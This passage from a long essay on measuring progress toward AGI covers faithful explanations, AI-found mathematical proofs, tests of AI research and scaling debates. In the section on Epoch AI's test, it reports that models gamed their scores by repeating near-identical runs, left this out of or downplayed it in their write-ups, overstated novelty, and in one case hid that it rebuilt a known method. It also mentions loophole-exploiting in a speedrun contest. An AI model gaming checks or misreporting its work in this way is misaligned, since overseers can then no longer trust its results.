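The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score do not include explanation as a separate item. If AGI means matching people, it is reasonable to require that a system can give good reasons for its conclusions and correct them when someone finds a mistake. AGI cannot require explanations that are always faithful, because people don't always give faithful ones. But people can accurately report some kinds of reasoning, such as a calculation they have just done on paper, and a system that could not do even this would fall short of them.

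It is harder to say whether models' explanations are more or less faithful than people's, because nobody appears to have given people and current models the same test. Young's models acknowledged most of the hints that influenced them, whereas none of the shoppers mentioned position. But the hints were sentences the models had just read, while people hardly notice position.

Faithfulness can matter a lot even if intelligence does not depend on it. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant because of their address, but gives lack of experience as the reason. The applicant may really lack experience, and that may even justify the decision, but somebody checking for discrimination needs to know about the address. People misreport their motives too, so investigators compare many decisions instead of relying on what an employer says. They can do the same with a model, and can also rerun it with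 only the address changed.

Researchers do not always take this precaution. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought, and estimated that 21.7% relied on the text as an account of how the model worked. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did. GPT-4o classified the papers, so the figures are approximate. Barez and colleagues note that chains of thought can still reveal problems, but ask researchers to test their faithfulness before relying on them.

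### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a conclusion can be justified well enough that readers don't have to trust its author, whether a person or an AI. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that check proofs written in a formal language. They reject a proof if any step doesn't follow from the axioms, definitions or earlier results. Readers still have to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean.

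On November 6, 2026, the startup PSI (Physical Superintelligence) announced its result in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made the conjecture to find out whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of bits while reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer. The proof shows that for nearly all strings, a quantum computer cannot do this.

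The conjecture itself is about polynomials. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, with a degree d of at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI gives a small example with four bits:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2 when x₂ is 1 and not at all when x₂ is 0, so its influence, averaged over both cases, is 0.02. By symmetry, the influence of x₂ is also 0.02.

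An ordinary computer can simulate the quantum one by repeatedly reading the most influential bit until the value of f hardly depends on the remaining bits. It can then predict the answer without reading them. In the example, reading x₄ reduces the variance of f from 0.0725 to 0.01. This method is fast only if there is always a bit with enough influence. The theorem guarantees that, however many bits there are, at least one has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance.

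In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson, one of the two people behind the conjecture, explains that he believes a proof he had not yet understood because Lean had certified it and other experts had gone through and understood it. Four of those experts, from MIT and Stanford, had already written an exposition for other mathematicians. The proof was therefore justified before most specialists could understand it, and people then did extra work to make it understandable.

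By contrast, an earlier proof of the same conjecture seemed easy to follow but contained a fallacy. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced the 19-page proof in 2019, and Aaronson, who had not yet studied it carefully, wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it looked "very approachable and clear".

The Lean proof may leave out the model's wrong turns and its reasons for trying one idea before another, so it is not a faithful explanation of how the model found the proof. Mathematicians leave these out of their papers too, and this does not make the theorem less certain. Few other conclusions can be supported this way. Lean can check that a diagnosis follows from formal rules and test results, but not that the laboratory tested the right patient's blood.

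## Inventing new concepts and methods

A proof checker can confirm that an argument is valid, but not that its ideas are new. A solver applying a known idea has to notice that it fits the case at hand, as some of Gick and Holyoak's readers did with the general's plan, while a solver inventing something has to come up with a concept or method that nobody taught it. In 1990 the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new only to the person who has them, such as Pythagoras' theorem for a pupil who works it out alone, from ideas that are new to the world.

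Multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) gives an example of both application and invention. The ordinary way to multiply two matrices with two rows and two columns takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. Anyone who knows Strassen's method can also multiply four-by-four matrices, by cutting them into blocks and using the method twice, which takes

7 × 7 = 49

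multiplications. That is application. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models rewrite programs and the system keeps those that score well, found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Repeating Strassen's method could never have produced it.

Even so, how much AlphaEvolve invented is debatable. It improved a program for a kind of numerical search that people already used, and the search found the 48 products. Shmuel Winograd had already published a method with 48 multiplications in 1968, but it requires a × b to equal b × a. That is true of numbers but not of blocks, so his method can't be repeated on larger matrices as Strassen's can. The new step was therefore a 48-multiplication method that also works on blocks. Jean-Guillaume Dumas and two colleagues soon found a version that doesn't need complex numbers.

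Applying known methods is hard to distinguish from inventing new ones because inventions use known parts. The number of possible combinations soon becomes enormous, as it does in program search, so finding the one that solves a problem can be harder than defining a new concept.

A partial test of a new idea is whether it is useful again. AlexNot used program length to choose between rules, and by the same measure a concept is worth adding if its uses save more bits in total than its definition takes. A concept that takes 40 bits to define and saves 15 bits per use meets this standard on the third use, when it has saved 45 bits. Strassen's method passes the test easily. It is too early to tell for a proof that is a few weeks old.

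### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, an older introduction to the ARC tests, states that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery. Faisal reports that ARC Prize aims to launch ARC-AGI-4, its planned test of this "invention gap", in the first quarter of 2027. In its post on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize confirms that it is looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation, but gives no name or date for the test.

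Such a test is hard to design because the designers need a way to judge an answer they don't already know. If they knew it, the idea would not be new to the world. Open problems in mathematics avoid this difficulty because a program can check a proof that nobody has seen before.

### New mathematics in 2026

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s, by July 2026. The conjecture says that if a network of points joined by lines stays connected when any one line is removed, then it has a collection of loops that together use every line exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces work because each edge borders two faces. The difficulty was proving this for every such network, including those with no obvious faces.

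In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The question is whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow reaches infinite speed in a finite time. A much simpler equation shows how this can happen. If a speed v starts at 1 and grows at a rate of v², then

v = 1 / (1 − t)

The speed is 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9, and it becomes infinite at t = 1. In a real fluid, internal friction works against such growth. The proof shows that blow-up can still happen under a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all ran the whole time, they did about 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 years.

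In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had already proved that local smoothing implies the other two, so only the proof of local smoothing was new. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help.

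These problems had resisted experts for decades, so the models must have found either a new idea or a combination of known ones that the experts had missed. ARC Prize seems to favour the second explanation. According to Faisal, it describes 2026 as the year in which AI could exhaustively work through open problems "once they are formalised". People did choose and state these problems, but solving a precisely stated problem can still require invention. The matrix problem was just as precise before Strassen found the method with seven multiplications in 1969.

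It can also be hard to tell whose idea a proof uses. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the Navier–Stokes method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents may have carried out a human idea very quickly, which would be weaker evidence of invention.

On October 6, OpenAI posted a wider sample of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and solved or made progress on 372 of them, roughly 9%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A correct solution to a problem listed as open may not be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know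 of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers.

### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a different kind of test, from Epoch AI, of whether a model can make a discovery that is new to it but that people have already made. The target was SDPO, a training method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026).

SDPO addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose a model writes a program with one wrong token and the program fails. The usual method uses only the fact that the attempt failed, so it makes every token in the attempt less likely, including the correct ones. SDPO also uses the error message. It puts the message in the model's context and has the same model recalculate the probability of each token it wrote. If the probability of the wrong token falls from 60% to 6%, the training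 signal for that token is roughly

ln(0.06 / 0.60) ≈ −2.3

Tokens whose probability hardly changes get a signal near zero. The model is then trained to make the better choices without the message. Learning from context and training one model to imitate another were already familiar, so this human invention was also a new combination of known ideas.

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each and no internet access. Their task was to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then calculated

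share of SDPO's gain = (new method − existing method) / (SDPO − existing method)

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that broke the rules, Sol achieved 15%, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. If the scores from such runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the new method does nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were.

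GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI finished its report, and they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention this, though it had searched the code it was given for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several bad results. Neither model matched the paper, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the full text.

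Because the newer models knew the answer, their scores don't measure whether they could have invented it, but they make the earlier scores harder to interpret. If a model can fall short even when it knows the idea, Sol's 15% may reflect trouble carrying out an idea as well as trouble coming up with one. Epoch AI also chose a method that had worked, and many human researchers with the same question and budget might have found nothing as good. Owen and Bye don't report a comparison with human researchers.

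### Research judged by people who had done it

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) used expert judges instead of a target score. Agents investigated the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and wrote their own papers. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers, a method Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluation.

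Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Nature Portfolio article, reports that the system worked on two questions: how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The system ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a modified OpenClaw harness. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of computing, internet access and a tool that simulated peer review.

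The agents did all the engineering without human help. They ran hundreds of experiments, wrote a credible review of earlier work and caught their own fabrications. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, they did not try to cheat. But the original authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The agents settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't reconsider when their methods failed. They reviewed their own work too leniently and kept narrowing their conclusions until little of interest remained. They also left much of their time and computing unused. A second test with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and a different harness produced the same failures, so the problem was not specific to Opus 4.8. Some researchers quoted by Huxiu still think a stricter harness would fix part of it.

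Two questions are a small sample, and the judges may have preferred their own approach, but they knew the subject far better than ordinary reviewers. Peer review, the usual alternative, is a weak test. For example, an earlier system called AI Scientist submitted three papers for peer review at a conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, considers peer review an unreliable measure of quality, especially for AI research.

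### Why mathematics went better

GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture but achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain, so the contrast does not come simply from testing weaker models on research. One likely reason is the cost of finding out whether an idea works. Suppose each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of success. With 10,000 independent attempts and a program to check them, at least one success is almost certain:

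1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

If testing a training method takes 30 hours of processor time, 3,000 hours pay for only 100 attempts, and the chance drops to

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The numbers are invented, and real agents learn from one another's failures, but a rare good idea is much easier to find when each idea takes little effort to check. After its 2025 competition, ARC Prize argued that AI reasoning succeeds where a model knows enough about the subject and can verify its answers.

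A contest to train a small image-recognition network as fast as possible provides some support. Each training run takes only seconds, so a model can test many ideas. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 came up with real innovations, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made only superficial changes. Fable 5 scored 2% on Epoch AI's task, but this contest was a narrower problem. As the title indicates, Fable 5 was also the best at exploiting loopholes in the contest.

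The contrast may come partly from how many problems the models could try. OpenAI's unreleased model made no reported progress on about 91% of its problems, but the 372 successes got the attention. If models had the same 9% chance of success on each of the three research questions, they would fail all three about 75% of the time (0.91³ ≈ 0.75). The comparison is rough because people had already found good answers to the research questions, while some of the mathematical problems may be far harder.

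Judgement matters too, along with cost and luck. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had money and time left for more experiments when they stopped, but they lacked the judgement to see that a hypothesis was failing and that another was worth trying. Agents working on a proof need this judgement too, but Lean will at least reject a proof that doesn't work. The research agents had only their own simulated reviewers, which were too lenient.

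## Competing explanations of the gaps

In 2026 some AI agents proved famous conjectures, but other agents could not tell that their own research hypotheses were failing. Researchers disagree about the cause of such gaps. Some expect them to close as developers use more computing power and better algorithms. Others think today's systems lack a component that further training will not supply. Some tests may also be faulty, or comparing machines with people may be misleading. A gap can have several causes, but each explanation leads to a different prediction about what would close it.

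### More compute and better algorithms

In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, trained many language models of different sizes. They found that pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell smoothly as compute grew. For compute C and a constant k,

L = k · C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute lowers the loss, a measure of prediction error, by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. The pattern was regular enough for OpenAI to predict GPT-4's loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The simplest scaling argument extends this pattern to abilities, on the view that the same kind of network, made large enough, will eventually do whatever people can. But the formula predicts only the loss, and doesn't show which abilities come with it.

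*Scaling Laws and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a summary of one of Kaplan's talks, credits progress mainly to more compute and data. But on December 4, 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates for GPT-4, from 2023, are about 2 × 10²⁵, so these Claude models used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4.

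Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed using pretraining loss as a shared measure of models (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Pretraining loss does not measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives figures from Kaplan's reply, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
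|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the largest model OpenAI had released and predicts text best of the four, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models.

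This evidence counts against the claim that larger pretraining runs are enough, but not against the importance of compute in general. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute, and so do the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as a reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or data. The two contributions multiply:

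effective compute = operations × efficiency

If a company uses four times as many operations and its methods become ten times as efficient, effective compute grows 40-fold. Efficiency then accounts for log 10 / log 40, or about 62%, of the growth. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates the real share at perhaps 60% or 80%. The two contributions can't be fully separated, because some methods save more in larger runs, and part of their gain would disappear without the increase in scale.

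If this explanation is right, successive models with much the same design should close the gaps without a special component for each missing ability. GPT-6 Astra's sudden success on ARC-AGI-3 seems to fit this prediction, but OpenAI has disclosed too little about the model for outsiders to know how much its design differs from that of earlier models.

### A missing component

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks language models need explicit symbols and rules, like those used in older AI programs. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows the appeal of such rules. The player must move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, then moves the n − 1 on top of it. This rule works for any n, while a network trained on towers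 of three discs may not have learned anything that applies to four.

Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026) argues for hybrids in which neural networks recognise patterns and symbolic programs help with planning and reasoning. He cites an experiment by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University on a robotic version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Their hybrid solved the three-block task 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best vision-language-action model. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the vision-language-action models never did. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was built for this purpose, and that a general system would have to work out for itself what each task requires.

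Yann LeCun looks for the missing component in knowledge of the physical world. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his argument at a conference in July that language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. His company, AMI, is developing world models. In the design LeCun has proposed, the system reduces what it observes to an abstract state s, leaving out details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. For a possible action a, it then predicts the next state:

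s′ = f(s, a)

The system plans by trying out sequences of actions in the model and choosing the one it predicts will end closest to its goal. A robot could then avoid knocking over a glass without having to break one first.

Richard Sutton objects that current models stop learning. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, he says that all learning is continual and that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed believe the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximation of the world. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used units in the network. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about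 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

Sutton also thinks many people misunderstand world models. He considers it extremely narrow to build them as low-level physics simulators, according to ScienceNet's *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026), a Chinese news report. He wants a model that can answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" His view may be closer to LeCun's than it sounds, since LeCun's design also predicts abstract states rather than every physical detail.

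These views make different predictions. If Marcus is right, adding symbolic machinery should help most on larger or stranger versions of a familiar problem. If LeCun is right, a system with a learned world model should pick up physical tasks after little practice, while language models of any size should keep failing at them. If Sutton is right, a system whose weights keep changing should still be improving after months in a job, by which time a system that relies on notes will have stopped improving. Nobody appears to have run LeCun's or Sutton's comparison with frontier models. GPT-6.2 Astra's successes at controlling a simulated humanoid are some evidence against LeCun's view, though the failures with laundry and dishes are what he would expect.

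### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium length, but beyond a certain length the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, one of the four puzzles, did not prevent the collapse.

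Marcus, in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, treated the paper as strong evidence against the idea that these models reason reliably. The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the failures to the test, arguing that long solutions exceeded the models' output limit and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Marcus dismisses the reply as an error-ridden joke written by AI. Alex Lawsen, who produced it with Claude, said it began as a joke, but its objections can still be checked.

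A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The table assumes ten tokens per move. Its last column gives the chance of a perfect solution if each move independently has a 99.9% chance of being right.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
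| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

The limit makes 13 discs impossible but leaves plenty of room for ten, where the models were already failing. The objection therefore explains only the failures on the longest puzzles. The last column shows another partial explanation, which is that accuracy on whole puzzles can collapse even if accuracy on each move stays the same. In 2023 LeCun used the same arithmetic to argue that models writing one token at a time are bound to fail on long answers. His argument assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake, but reasoning models often notice and correct their errors.

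The critics were right that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Pairs of people must cross under restrictions on who may be left together, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, although it could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves.

In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests using only solvable crossings, and the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles that large require a boat that holds at least four people. Such a boat can take any number of pairs across by repeating one pattern, so these puzzles may be easier than they look. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at about eight discs, even when they could give the solution in stages.

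In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, making more than a million moves without an error. Each call to the model produced one proposed move, and the system repeated the call until one move had a clear lead in votes. Even a majority of three independent votes would cut an error rate of 0.1% per move to about 0.0003%, raising the chance of a perfect ten-disc solution from 36% to 99.7%. People had supplied the strategy and divided the work into steps, so the result shows that a system can suppress small errors over a very long task, but not that the model could have organised the task itself. Marcus could also reasonably call the system a hybrid, since an ordinary program coordinates the model's answers.

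If a gap is an artefact of the test, fixing the test should remove it without changing the model. ARC Prize saw this on ARC-AGI-3 when it let GPT-6 Astra keep its private reasoning. A similar change still left GPT-5.6 Sol far from a perfect score, so the test accounted for at most part of that model's gap.

### Comparing machines with people

Even a well-made test can mislead if a machine achieves the same competence as people in a different way. Abilities that go together in people may not go together in a machine, so a test result that would indicate a general weakness or strength in a person may indicate only a narrow one in a model.

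Differences in test conditions can also make a gap appear. In 2022 Andrew Lampinen re-examined a finding that language models were worse than people at sentences with clauses nested inside one another. The people had received instructions and practice, but the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people had, and they could also handle deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

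Comparing AI with people also requires a scale, but Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Suppose, for example, that a model playing ARC-AGI-3 first takes four times as many actions as the human baseline, then twice as many, then the same number. The benchmark's squared formula would raise its score from 6% to 25% to 100%, so the second improvement would look four times as large as the first. With a plain ratio, the scores would be 25%, 50% and 100%, and the second improvement would look twice as large.

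This explanation predicts that people and models will keep making different mistakes even when their average scores match. The negative correlation between human and model accuracy on *Humanity's First Exam* supports it. But people can too easily use this explanation to excuse any failure. A model that miscounts boxes is no use to a warehouse that needs them counted, whatever else the model can do.

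### How some dated predictions turned out

In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that language models could not learn some things from text, such as that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering questions about this example correctly. Later models may have seen discussions of the interview, but they can also answer similar questions about other objects.

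Marcus did better in December 2022, when he predicted that GPT-4 would still invent facts, reason unreliably and fall short of AGI. All of this was true of GPT-4 when it came out three months later, and GPT-5 still invented facts in 2025. He was less successful in predicting that developers would be unable to connect GPT-4's output reliably to other programs, since coding agents now depend on such connections.

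Scott Alexander (2022) took the optimists' side in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, defending a prediction that later versions of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, would soon fix its many flaws. His evidence was that newer GPT models had fixed most of the errors on Marcus's earlier lists. He also bet that by June 2025 an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and he won. Marcus had replied that each new model was more likely to get any given example right, but that the underlying problem remained. Testing that reply requires new examples. GPT-6.2 Astra made few mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam*, which used prompts that earlier models had failed, so new failures are now much harder to find but have not disappeared.

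Elon Musk saw supplies of chips and electricity as the main limits on progress. In March 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, but it was not. Marcus recalls in *GPT-5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that many people had expected GPT-5 to be AGI, but it fell far short on the ten-ability scale.

In these four cases, the sceptics wrongly declared specific tasks impossible, and the optimists set too early a date for human-level AI. Four cases are too few to show which side forecasts better.

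### How the sceptics answered the results of 2026

In December 2025, Marcus still said that language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers had promised (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written on the day of ARC Prize's results, he accepts that the model looks like a genuine advance. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI system was building symbolic models of the games, because he had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

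Supporters of scaling can also cite this result, because Astra may have learned its symbolic notation through ordinary training, without developers adding symbols by hand. Marcus has a stronger case if OpenAI built in symbolic machinery. As he complains, outsiders don't know enough about how the system works to tell which happened.

Marcus also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. As of September 3, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them. One task is to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The computer-checked proofs of late 2026 suggest that AI is getting closer to doing this, but a system that can check its own proofs may still struggle to convert proofs written by others.

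IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026) reports that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on October 12, said language models excel at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most of the real world is much harder to predict. He pointed out that no robot can do a task without any training and no car can drive itself everywhere, while a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. He had already said in July that models handle symbols well, so this was not a new excuse. But "predictable" is an odd description of proofs that experts had failed to find for decades. It seems more relevant that a computer can check them. The teenager also has years of practice at seeing and moving before the first driving lesson, so the few hours are only part of the learning.

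Later evidence has weakened Sutton's claim of July 17 the most. Yicai's *强化学习之父* (2026) reports that he told a conference in Shanghai that AI based on human data could not generate new knowledge. By November, models had proved the local smoothing and Aaronson-Ambainis conjectures. Sutton could reply that these models also learned by reinforcement, and he has praised AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned mathematics partly from its own attempts at proofs. That reply would credit the proofs to learning from experience, but it would also mean that current models already do more than pass on what people know, which he had denied.
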